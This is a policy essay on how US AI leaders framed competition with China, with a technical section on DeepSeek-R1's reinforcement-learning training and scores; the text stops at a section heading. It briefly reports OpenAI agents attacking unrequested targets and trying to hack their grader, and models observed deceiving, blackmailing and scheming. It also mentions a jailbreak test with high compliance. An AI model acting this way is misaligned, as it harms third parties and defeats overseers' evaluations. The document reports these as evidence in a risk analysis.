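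Amodei's essay brought an existing school of thought to a wider audience. In a footnote, he credited a forthcoming RAND paper with the name "entente" and with roughly the plan he described. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* traces the thinking behind US chip policy partly to CSET, which combined arguments about the importance of AGI with research on China's dependence on foreign chips. The US had been restricting chip sales to China for two years when Amodei published his essay.

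### What he thought before 2024

Amodei's first job in AI, in 2014, was at the US laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He later worked at Google and OpenAI. His time at Baidu is consistent with his later position, because he objects to the Chinese state. In the ChinaTalk interview he said that he was concerned about authoritarian government wherever it exists, and that if China had liberalized over the previous 10 or 15 years, "my view on all of this would be completely different".

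That remark helps distinguish between the possible explanations. The fact he said would have changed his mind was about politics, so a weaker DeepSeek would not have had the same effect.

He also told ChinaTalk that he had long felt the US must stay ahead of China, and that "this is not anything new". He added that he was talking about it for the first time, which wasn't quite right, because he said later in the interview that export controls were part of what he had meant in his essay, published a few months before. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, so his word alone would be weak evidence.

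His record from 2023, before DeepSeek-V2, supports him to some extent. That July he raised the security of the AI supply chain, including chips, in testimony to a Senate committee. On a podcast the same year, as his ChinaTalk interviewer reminded him, he said a state that made stealing a model its top priority would succeed. Anthropic also published a safety policy in 2023 that requires stricter security for more capable models. The two highest security levels are meant to keep out state hackers, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that competition between the US and China was a large part of what the company had in mind.

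Protecting chips and models is a more modest aim than military superiority, so Amodei's position may have hardened between 2023 and October 2024. If it did, Chinese progress could have contributed. He said that Anthropic's awareness of DeepSeek had "informed our view of how things are going to evolve". But that remark was about how the competition would go, and he gave no sign that he had changed his mind about who ought to win it. The best reading is that his emphasis changed in 2024 and his plan became much more ambitious, but his underlying conviction stayed the same.

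### From a two-year lead to a slower frontier

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei explained how he reconciled beating China with being careful. If the two countries were level, he said, neither could risk stopping to make its systems safe. Opponents of US safety laws would say that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". But with a two-year lead, American developers could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. The US could gain that lead by accelerating, which leaves less time for care, or by holding China back. He preferred export controls because they widen the gap without making American companies hurry.

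Marc Andreessen had cited the threat from China as a reason to oppose safety regulation, but Amodei cited it in support of chip controls, which he argued would let the US regulate AI without falling behind China.

Amodei thought the US could lead China by two years at most, but the lead has averaged only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Six months of safety work would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

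Amodei and his company kept returning to the subject of China. In January 2026 he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize power. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presented two scenarios for 2028. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added proposals for US legislation.

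| Date | Lead wanted | Restrictions on China | Cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A clear one, even if temporary | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Benefits once it stops competing |
| Early 2025 | Two years | The H20 as well | Worth trying, but he expected little |
| January 2026 | Predominance for a coalition of democracies | Data centres as well | Some hope on biological weapons, little elsewhere |
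| May 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Smuggled chips, rented chips abroad and distillation as well | Safety talks, preferably with a large US lead |
| September 2026 | The existing US lead, kept while slowing down | Chips, equipment, smuggling and remote access | The last of three steps towards a slower pace |
| November 2026 | Enough that authoritarian states do not build AI first | Export controls stay | Coordination on safety |

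Amodei's support for chip export controls never changed, whether the news about Chinese AI was good or bad. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek's success made the controls even more important. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that China's shortage of computing power seemed to be getting worse, and concluded that the US should tighten the controls and extend its lead. Both arguments can be right. But if the policy is justified whether China is strong or weak, measurements of Chinese models can't show that it is wrong. This would be expected if the policy is based on a belief about the Chinese government.

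ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes a similar point more harshly, saying the company's position rests on unquestioned beliefs. The charge fits the 2024 essay better than the 2026 paper, which contains a lot of evidence. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic chose these facts to support its case, but they are evidence about how Chinese systems might be used, which the 2024 essay left almost entirely to the reader's judgment.

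Amodei's essay of September 2026 is an example of a real strategic update, because he named the developments that had changed his mind and said roughly when they had happened. In early 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that the evidence of danger from AI was nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers hold back, but that truly compelling evidence might change this. By September 2026, two developments had convinced him to call for a slowdown. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them.

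The October 2024 passage on China contains nothing comparable. Amodei was now willing to slow down, but he still wanted to keep chips from China.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

Supporting export controls does Anthropic little direct harm, and the controls hold back some of its competitors. Action against distillation helps the company in the same way. After the September essay, Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

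Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or another restricted region. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that no other frontier developer had gone so far. Anthropic gave up paying customers that its rivals could keep, but it also protected itself against distillation by those customers. The ban is therefore reasonable evidence of sincerity, though weaker than a measure with no commercial benefit would be.

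Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit hurts the leader least, because it also holds back everyone trying to catch up, so slowing down was a smaller sacrifice than it might look. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage. He gave up more when he acted alone and agreed to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's and report incidents.

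Some of what he wrote in January 2026 was against his interests. He listed democracies as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party, and put AI companies fourth. Anthropic supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies, yet he wanted to ban governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. If he had been using China only to win contracts, he would have had little reason to tell his customers what not to do. These limits fit someone who fears concentrated power in general and thinks China is the worst case of it.

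Export controls on chips have fit both Amodei's beliefs and his company's interests throughout, so his support for them can't show which of the two drives him. His company's interests may have shaped his beliefs, but that is a weaker explanation for the customer ban and the limits on democratic governments.

### Tegmark's objection: nobody wins a race to uncontrollable AI

Within a week of Amodei's 2024 essay, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, published a reply called *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that "scaling quickly" means racing to build AGI, that China would respond by racing too, and that both sides would then neglect safety. He called this a "suicide race" because developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and if nobody can control the winner's system, both sides lose.

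A simple formula shows where he and Amodei disagree. Let *w* be the probability that democracies build powerful AI first, and *c* the probability that its builders can control it. If a world run by AI-equipped autocrats and a world run by uncontrolled AI are equally bad, then

probability of a good outcome = *w* × *c*

Racing raises *w* and lowers *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises *w* from 50% to 80%:

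| Effect of racing on control | Good outcome without racing | Good outcome with racing |
|---|---|---|
| *c* falls from 90% to 70% | 45% | 56% |
| *c* falls from 50% to 20% | 25% | 16% |

Racing pays off only if it improves the odds of winning by a larger factor than it reduces the odds of controlling AGI. Tegmark thinks the odds of controlling any AGI built soon are very low, in which case it hardly matters who wins. One reader of his essay said the decision also depends on whether permanent authoritarian rule is as likely, or as bad, as loss of control. Someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than dictatorship should be more reluctant to race than the formula suggests.

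Amodei said in January 2026 that disaster is a real risk but not the default. He thought the usual argument, that capable systems will inevitably seek power, rests on too many hidden assumptions. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He also admitted that developers had already seen models deceive, blackmail and scheme. The incident with OpenAI's agents later that year was evidence for a lower *c*, and his call for a slowdown brought him somewhat closer to Tegmark's position.

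Amodei did not accept Tegmark's alternative. Tegmark wanted countries to keep developing "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific purposes, but to allow AGI only once its developers could quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He expected the US and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to do the same.

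The comparison with medicines leaves out the military incentive. Approving a dangerous drug mostly harms a country's own patients, but secretly building AGI might give a country power over its rivals if it can control the system. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can cover all American companies, but that no authority has that power over both the US and China. Tegmark would reply that a government has no reason to cheat if it is convinced it would lose control of AGI. Tegmark's plan therefore depends on persuading both governments of the danger, and in early 2025 Amodei thought the evidence needed to do that was still missing.

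### Does the strategy provoke the race it fears?

If Chinese leaders read that American companies want military superiority over them, they may start the crash programme that the strategy was supposed to prevent. US government reports from 2024 contained no evidence that China was already racing to AGI, so the strategy risked provoking a race that may not have begun.

China's commerce ministry called the September 2026 essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also wanting to slow China down. The ministry's reaction is weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do, because the government would condemn chip controls whoever proposed them. But Xiang's complaint raises a real difficulty, because a country that agrees to slow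 down while it is behind may give up its chance to catch up.

Some Chinese engineers also seem to resent Anthropic's position. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He was mainly worried that a few companies would keep the best systems for themselves, and the race he described was between companies. His post is evidence that Anthropic's position has antagonized some of the people whose restraint it would need, but not that the Chinese state has begun to race.

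Amodei's reply, as he told ChinaTalk, is that two rival states with different systems of government will compete over such a valuable technology by default, without being provoked. China set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 back in 2017, well before his essay and the chip controls. Talks have also continued despite the controls. In November 2026, he welcomed a US-China agreement on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

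The strategy's offer to China has a more serious weakness. In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that adversaries receive all the benefits of AI if they give up competing with democracies. But in the same essay he hoped that uncensored AI would help dissidents undermine repressive governments, and in January 2026 he wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. The Communist Party would have to accept a bargain with a coalition that hoped to see it fall, and it might prefer to keep competing and risk losing.

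The offer is also hard to deliver. Amodei told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent models to Chinese users for cancer research or cleaner energy and block any military requests. About seven months later, Anthropic tightened its ban on Chinese-owned customers. By 2026 it was accusing Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. If selling access helps China catch up, the offer weakens the military superiority that the strategy also depends on.

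### Can anyone hold a lead?

Even a coalition that gets ahead may not stay ahead. DeepSeek and Alibaba released reasoning models only about ten weeks after OpenAI released its first, and Amodei accepted that it would be "quite challenging" to protect the best models from theft by a state for two years. He hoped it could be done with US counterintelligence and with AI systems that are good at computer security.

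Amodei's case for a lasting lead rests on AI that helps build better AI. He wrote in January 2026 that if each generation of AI designs the next, the leading country may be able to keep extending its lead. In May, Anthropic made the related argument that developers with more chips can run more experiments and so also find better methods. On this view, a seven-month lead could matter a great deal if it came at the right moment.

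But in September he proposed restraining this same process of AI improving itself. Limiting its speed would mean giving up much of what might have made the US lead permanent, while leaving it unchecked would risk losing control of the AI. Bauschard asks why, in that case, anyone should assume that the US would still be in charge of the system that won. Amodei proposes that the US slow down while export controls hold China back by at least as much. This plan depends heavily on those controls, which smugglers and foreign data centres have already weakened.

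RAND, which had given Amodei the name for his strategy, published a proposal in 2026 that avoids this dependence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the US make its AI industry more resilient, prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than count on winning the race or try to slow it. The US could start doing all of this without knowing how far behind China is.

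## Did the 2024 warnings follow the evidence?

Altman's July 2024 article was consistent with the public evidence about Chinese AI, but he does not seem to have based it on that evidence. He was right that the US led and cautious about how long the lead would last. The support he gave for his worry dated from 2017, and his message hardly changed in December, after Chinese developers had shown much more. By contrast, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, named the Chinese models that had changed his mind.

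### Altman's article, claim by claim

Ma quotes Altman as writing that the US "currently has a lead in AI development". That was true by any reasonable measure. The best Chinese language models were about as good as GPT-4, which was 16 months old, and Google and OpenAI had both since released better models. Many Chinese programmers put up with unreliable connections to use OpenAI's models through paid middlemen or virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, takes this as a strong sign that the Chinese alternatives were not as good.

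He then called continued US leadership "far from guaranteed". This is hard to dispute, since even a large lead is not guaranteed to last. His reasons were authoritarian governments' willingness to spend, Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would rule the world, and China's goal of leading by 2030. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) dates both Putin's remark and China's goal to 2017, and describes talk of an AI arms race as already growing. Putin was talking about how valuable AI would be, and the Chinese government was setting a target, so neither is evidence of what Chinese developers had achieved by 2024.

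Ma and Axios both summarized the article in detail, and neither mentions a Chinese model, a Chinese company or a measurement of Chinese progress in it. Such evidence was easy to find. That same week, a *New York Times* report, which Deccan Herald reprinted, argued that China was catching up and gave examples:

- Kuaishou had opened its video generator, Kling, to users worldwide the day before Altman's article appeared.
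- Critics had mocked 01.AI in late 2023 for building on Meta's open model. Six months later its new model was near the top of a chatbot ranking.
- Alibaba's new model led a ranking of open models.
- A team from Stanford University had announced a model that turned out to be based on a Chinese one.

The reporters still put the US ahead. They quoted Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, who thought Chinese companies were good at improving on American work but less good at inventing something completely new.

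A newspaper article aimed at politicians has little room for benchmarks, and Altman may not have wanted to advertise his competitors, so the omission is only moderate evidence that Chinese models weren't what worried him.

His boldest claims were about what authoritarian governments would do with a lead in AI. One was that they would keep a close hold on its scientific, medical and educational benefits. The evidence that week was mixed. Alibaba and DeepSeek were giving away their best models, while OpenAI was not. But Kling returned error messages when users mentioned Xi Jinping, which showed the Chinese state's control over AI products. Nobody could test how the Chinese government would behave if it were ahead.

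Altman also attributed the US lead to a political system that lets companies, entrepreneurs and academics innovate. If he was right, the US had some reason to expect to stay ahead, because China was not going to adopt that system soon.

### From Beijing to Fox News

Thirteen months earlier, Altman had told the conference in Beijing that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher" (Zheng, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*). His host was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit supported by China's science ministry. Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had named the academy one of three frontrunners in AI innovation. Altman was therefore already taking Chinese AI seriously when he asked for China's help with AI safety.

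The 2017 remark and the 2017 plan were almost six years old when he asked for cooperation in 2023, so they can't explain why he asked for a US-led coalition in 2024 instead.

Chinese progress is a better explanation than the one Altman gave. In June 2023, no Chinese model matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. By July 2024 two roughly did, and an executive who had watched that happen might well have become less confident. But OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, seven weeks after his article, so Altman almost certainly knew in July that it was coming. The public didn't, and it gave him a reason to expect the US to pull further ahead.

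Some of the change may be due to the different audiences. It was natural to praise Chinese researchers in Beijing and to call for American leadership in Washington. If Altman did warn US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project, what he said in Beijing was not his whole view.

Late 2024 offers a better test, because the audience stayed the same while the evidence changed. On 6 November, just after Donald Trump's election victory, Altman wrote that it was "critically important" for the US to keep its lead in AI "with democratic values" (Pringle, 2024). When a Fox News interviewer asked him about competition with China on 1 December, he answered that the US needed the best AI infrastructure in the world and that Trump would be very good at providing it (The Korea Times, 2024).

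DeepSeek had shown its first reasoning model 11 days before that interview, and Alibaba had released one four days before it. These were the strongest signs of Chinese progress so far, yet neither Pringle nor Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman looking forward to working with Trump admin* reports that Altman mentioned them. He would not need to change his mind again if he had already done so in July, but if Chinese models were the cause, one would expect him to cite the best examples yet. He later said that competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese open models had influenced OpenAI's decision to release its own open-weight model (The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*).

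### How the year's statements compare with the evidence

In this table, "level" means the public evidence supported the claim, "ahead" means the speaker claimed more than the evidence supported, and "behind" means the speaker understated Chinese progress.

| Date in 2024 | Statement | Strongest public evidence that week | Claim compared with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Leopold Aschenbrenner: Chinese models are second-tier at best, but China could catch up by building faster and stealing | DeepSeek-V2, about level with GPT-4 and with a design of its own | Standing: slightly behind. Speed: ahead. Aims: level. Consequences: ahead |
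| Late July | Mark Zuckerberg: the US can't always be years in front, but a few months' lead adds up | DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B | Standing: level. Speed: level |
| 25 July | Altman: the US leads but may not keep its lead | The same two models, and Kling | Standing: level. Speed: level. Aims: level. Consequences: ahead |
| 11 October | Amodei: democracies need a clear lead in powerful AI | Qwen2.5-72B, about four months behind; no Chinese reasoning model | Standing and speed: no claim. Consequences: ahead |
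| November and December | Schmidt: China has caught up or nearly so | Qwen2.5-72B and Hunyuan-Large, then two reasoning previews | Standing: slightly ahead. Speed: level |
| 1 December | Altman: the US and its allies need to lead | Two reasoning previews, ten to eleven weeks after OpenAI's | Standing: level. Speed: no claim |

Going further than the evidence does not make a claim about consequences false, since nobody could test such claims yet.

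Altman and Amodei did not exaggerate how good Chinese models were. Altman's claim about the speed of Chinese progress was so cautious that it would have fit the evidence in almost any year, and Amodei made no claim about speed in his passage on China. The case for a new strategy rested mainly on the part of their argument that evidence from new models could not confirm or refute.

### What other leaders concluded

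Schmidt, who had chaired an advisory board to the Pentagon, is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind because of Chinese models. In October 2023 he thought China was "a couple years behind" because it lacked chips and Chinese-language training text (Harvard Gazette, 2023). In an interview about his new book, probably in November 2024, he said he had been wrong. He said Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models in the previous couple of weeks, "which I never thought would be possible" (CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*). He named Alibaba's Qwen and a second model, probably Tencent's Hunyuan, though the automatic transcript garbles the name. In December he said that China had caught up over the past six months "in a way that is remarkable" (Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*).

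He had started with too low an estimate and then raised it slightly too far. Qwen2.5 was about as good as an American model from May and clearly worse than OpenAI's o1-mini. But he gave both estimates and the evidence for the change, so anyone could check his reasoning. He had already predicted in 2023 that China would win the AI race, so he changed only his view of how close China was.

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the same competition to argue for openness rather than secrecy. According to Sun (2024), he said that closing American models would not keep them from China and that the US advantage lay in open, decentralized innovation. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so his conclusion suited his company, just as Altman's suited OpenAI. In August 2026, when Chinese models were much closer to the frontier, he again presented American open models as the answer to China,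 according to Nolan (2026).

Hassabis put more emphasis on cooperation. On his company's podcast in the summer of 2024, he cited China to explain why countries needed to agree on safety, since an AI system deployed there would not stay there. He favoured a shared international project for the last few years before AGI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The following February he called DeepSeek's model "probably the best work" out of China but saw no new scientific advance in it (NBC Miami, *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*). He also denied that it was unusually efficient (Fortune, 2025). Google had an interest in playing down a cheap competitor, but that same week he still called for international rules and regretted that countries seemed to be cooperating less (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025).

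TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Hassabis thought Chinese models were only months behind. A leader could therefore take Chinese progress seriously without adopting Altman's strategy. All of these men could judge from the models roughly how close China was, but the response each wanted depended on what he already believed about openness, cooperation and the Chinese government, and perhaps on what his company sold.

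### Aschenbrenner's essay

On 4 June 2024, seven weeks before Altman's article, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that superintelligence would soon follow. His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, made the fullest case that summer for beating China, and did so without claiming that Chinese models were good.

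He began with military power, arguing that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might therefore be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. In that war, Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

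He then argued that China could still compete. Chinese factories could make chips as advanced as those in Nvidia's A100, and in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the US has in total. Better algorithms might give American companies an advantage equal to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large, but he thought Chinese spies could easily steal those algorithms. He wrote that the top-level ideas could be explained in an hour-long phone call.

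Finally, he argued that only a long lead leaves time to pause for safety, a point Amodei later made to ChinaTalk. Once the US was clearly winning, he proposed, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI. Amodei's entente strategy, published four months later, has much in common with this plan.

Aschenbrenner was dismissive of the Chinese models themselves. He described many as copies of American open models and noted that 01.AI's Yi-Large had reached GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4 came out. He didn't mention DeepSeek-V2, which had its own design and had come out four weeks earlier. He also wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, so he did not think the Chinese state was already racing to build it.

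The chapter shows that in mid-2024 someone could argue for an urgent contest with China while thinking China was well behind. It is unknown whether the chapter influenced Altman. He and Aschenbrenner both wanted better security, more data centres and a coalition of democracies, but these ideas were circulating widely. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) reports that Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis.

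### Why expecting AGI sooner could change the strategy

A leader who comes to expect AGI in three years instead of twenty has reason to rethink policy on China even if Chinese developers make no progress. Slow remedies, such as diplomacy or political change in China, may come too late. The country that leads today is also more likely to still lead when AGI arrives. And if AI speeds up its own development, a short lead could grow. "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified," Schmidt said in November 2024, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024).

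Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that protecting the US lead for five years does 20 units of harm. If AGI arrives in that time, the policy cuts the chance that China gets there first from 15% to 5%, and a Chinese victory would do 1,000 units of harm. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within the five years, then

expected benefit = *p* × 10% × 1,000 = 100 × *p*

Given the same facts about China, a leader who puts *p* at 10% expects a benefit of 10 units and should reject the policy, while one who puts it at 40% expects 40 units and should support it.

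But racing may also make an accident more likely. If haste adds four percentage points to the chance of an equally bad disaster when AGI arrives, the net benefit at 40% falls from 40 units to 24, barely enough to justify the policy. If it adds ten points or more, no value of *p* justifies the policy, because earlier AGI makes both dangers more pressing. Shorter timelines can therefore strengthen the case for racing only if racing reduces the overall risk. They also make a Chinese victory less likely in one respect, since China would need years to build the chip factories it lacks.

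Kannegieter worried that leaders could use this reasoning to justify almost anything, including nationalizing laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers, if they believed that a contest for national survival would be over in a few years. He thought AGI by 2027 was unlikely, partly because language models could not reason. The best AI score on a set of abstract puzzles was then 43%, compared with 84% for people. That part of his argument soon became outdated, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models six weeks later. His point about policy still holds, because a forecast of imminent AGI deserves more scrutiny when it is used to justify drastic measures.

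This explanation fits Altman fairly well. He told Axios that "the future continues to come at us fast", and o1 was about to give him a new reason to think so. But Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently said that the company's unreleased models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. News accounts of Altman's article don't mention a date for AGI or any statement that he now expected it sooner. If shorter timelines did change his mind, he really revised his strategy, but in response to American progress.

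### Fear of theft

Worries about spying had also been growing for months. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen called American AI laboratories the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and wrote that the government should nationalize OpenAI at once (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). He later said he was mocking the idea of closed AI development, but Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work. Lu reports that Altman said on a podcast that month that he expected states to try to steal OpenAI's models as they became more capable.

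In June OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. On 4 July *The New York Times* revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal forum early in 2023 and stolen details of its technology. Executives had not told the public or the police, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. Altman's article appeared three weeks later, and the first of its four requests was for protection against hackers.

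Fear of theft explains that request well, and that fear does not depend on how good Chinese developers are. But if OpenAI was right about the hacker, the break-in was evidence of the company's weak defences, not of what China was doing. Fear of theft also does not explain why he wanted the country to build many more power plants.

### Incentives and the block on Chinese users

Altman had commercial and political reasons to make his case that summer. More data centres and power plants would help OpenAI directly, and GZERO Media detected a suggestion in his argument that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Just over three months before the election, Altman told Axios that the issue mattered more to the country than to either party, so he could use the argument whoever won. After the vote, it also gave him common ground with the incoming administration, whose vice-president,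 JD Vance, had suspected big AI companies of seeking regulation to keep out competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and a race of that kind would be a weaker reason for government help.

One sign that leaders believe a warning, rather than merely find it convenient, is that they give something up to act on it. OpenAI may have done so when it blocked developers in China from using its API, which lets other software use its models. News that it had warned those developers spread on 25 June, and the block took effect on 9 July, 16 days before Altman's article.

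OpenAI gave up some income by blocking access from China. Chinese start-ups were paying to build apps on its models, an industry insider says in Chen's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) points out that China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries, so the company was only enforcing an existing rule.

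The block also served OpenAI's interests by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on OpenAI's outputs, and by preparing the company for rules that the US government was already considering. The Commerce Department had proposed in January that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and a bill introduced in May would let the government control exports of AI models.

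Chinese businesses could still get the same models from Microsoft. On the day the news broke, Microsoft published instructions on Chinese social media for moving from OpenAI to its cloud service, Azure. Lu writes that customers reported no difficulty using OpenAI's models there, even to train their own models, a use that Microsoft said broke its terms. Microsoft told PYMNTS that its service had not changed, according to *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. In October, Microsoft cut off individual developers in mainland China but kept serving companies, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*.

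Because the route through Microsoft stayed open, OpenAI's block kept little from determined Chinese companies. That does not show the block was insincere, since OpenAI did not control Microsoft's decisions. The block may have helped OpenAI's Chinese competitors, who rushed to win the developers it cut off. Zhipu offered them 150 million free tokens, and Baidu made its flagship model free for the first time.

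The block is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders were sincerely worried about China, because they gave up a small, unofficial market and protected their technology in return. It is even weaker evidence that Chinese progress had changed their minds. OpenAI gave no reason for acting when it did, and fear of copying, hackers or new laws would explain the decision just as well.

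## Did DeepSeek-R1 prove the 2024 warnings right?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, six months after Altman's article. R1 confirmed his most cautious claim, that the US could not count on keeping its lead. But it did not put China ahead, and it came from a private company rather than a state programme. R1's success also does not show that Altman had good reasons for his warning when he made it.

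### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training V3, its open-weight model of December 2024. DeepSeek described the method in a January 2025 paper and gave more detail in the version later published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

Developers often teach a model to reason by showing it solutions that people wrote. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek first tried to do without such solutions. It took V3's base model, which had not yet learned how to answer users, and used reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. These included 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 from programming contests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

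Each training step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (There is also a reward for setting out the reasoning in the right format.)
3. The program compares each answer with the rest of the group: score = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with a limit on how far one step can change the model.

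Suppose 3 of 15 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer scores +2 and each wrong one −0.5. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group avoids the need for that model and saves a lot of memory and computation.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that the model learns nothing from a problem if all 15 of its answers are wrong. So the base model must already be good enough to get some problems right by luck. DeepSeek had tried the method on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and they hardly improved.

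Reinforcement learning worked with V3's base model. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 78% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, while the ordinary version of V3 solved 39% and the average human contestant 38%. During training, its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose to five to seven times the earlier rate. Kambhampati warns against reading too much into these words. The reward goes to every step of a correct answer, including dead ends, so the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its result.

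R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed Chinese and English in the same answer and followed formatting instructions only 47% of the time, compared with 86% for V3. To make R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a more readable style, and trained the base model on them. DeepSeek then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning.

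Training R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. That is about a twentieth of the cost the company reported for V3, the model R1 was built on.

### How close R1 came to o1

These are some of the scores that DeepSeek published, in percent:

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
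| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36 | 50 | 66 | 63 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 42 | 43 | 49 | 49 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59 | 76 | 72 | 76 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 50 | 12 | 53 | 62 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 25 | 30 | 30 | 47 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a computer can check the answers, but trailed it in factual knowledge and some practical coding. DeepSeek took o1's scores for this comparison from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. On a 2025 AIME exam, which DeepSeek could not have used in training, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12.

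Epoch AI gives R1 an ECI of 139.3. That is three points above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and three below the full o1, which was less than seven weeks old. The plausible ranges for R1 and o1 overlap slightly, so the gap between them could be smaller. Either way, R1 was closer to the US frontier than China's best model had been on any of the 2024 dates compared above.

### A shock for investors

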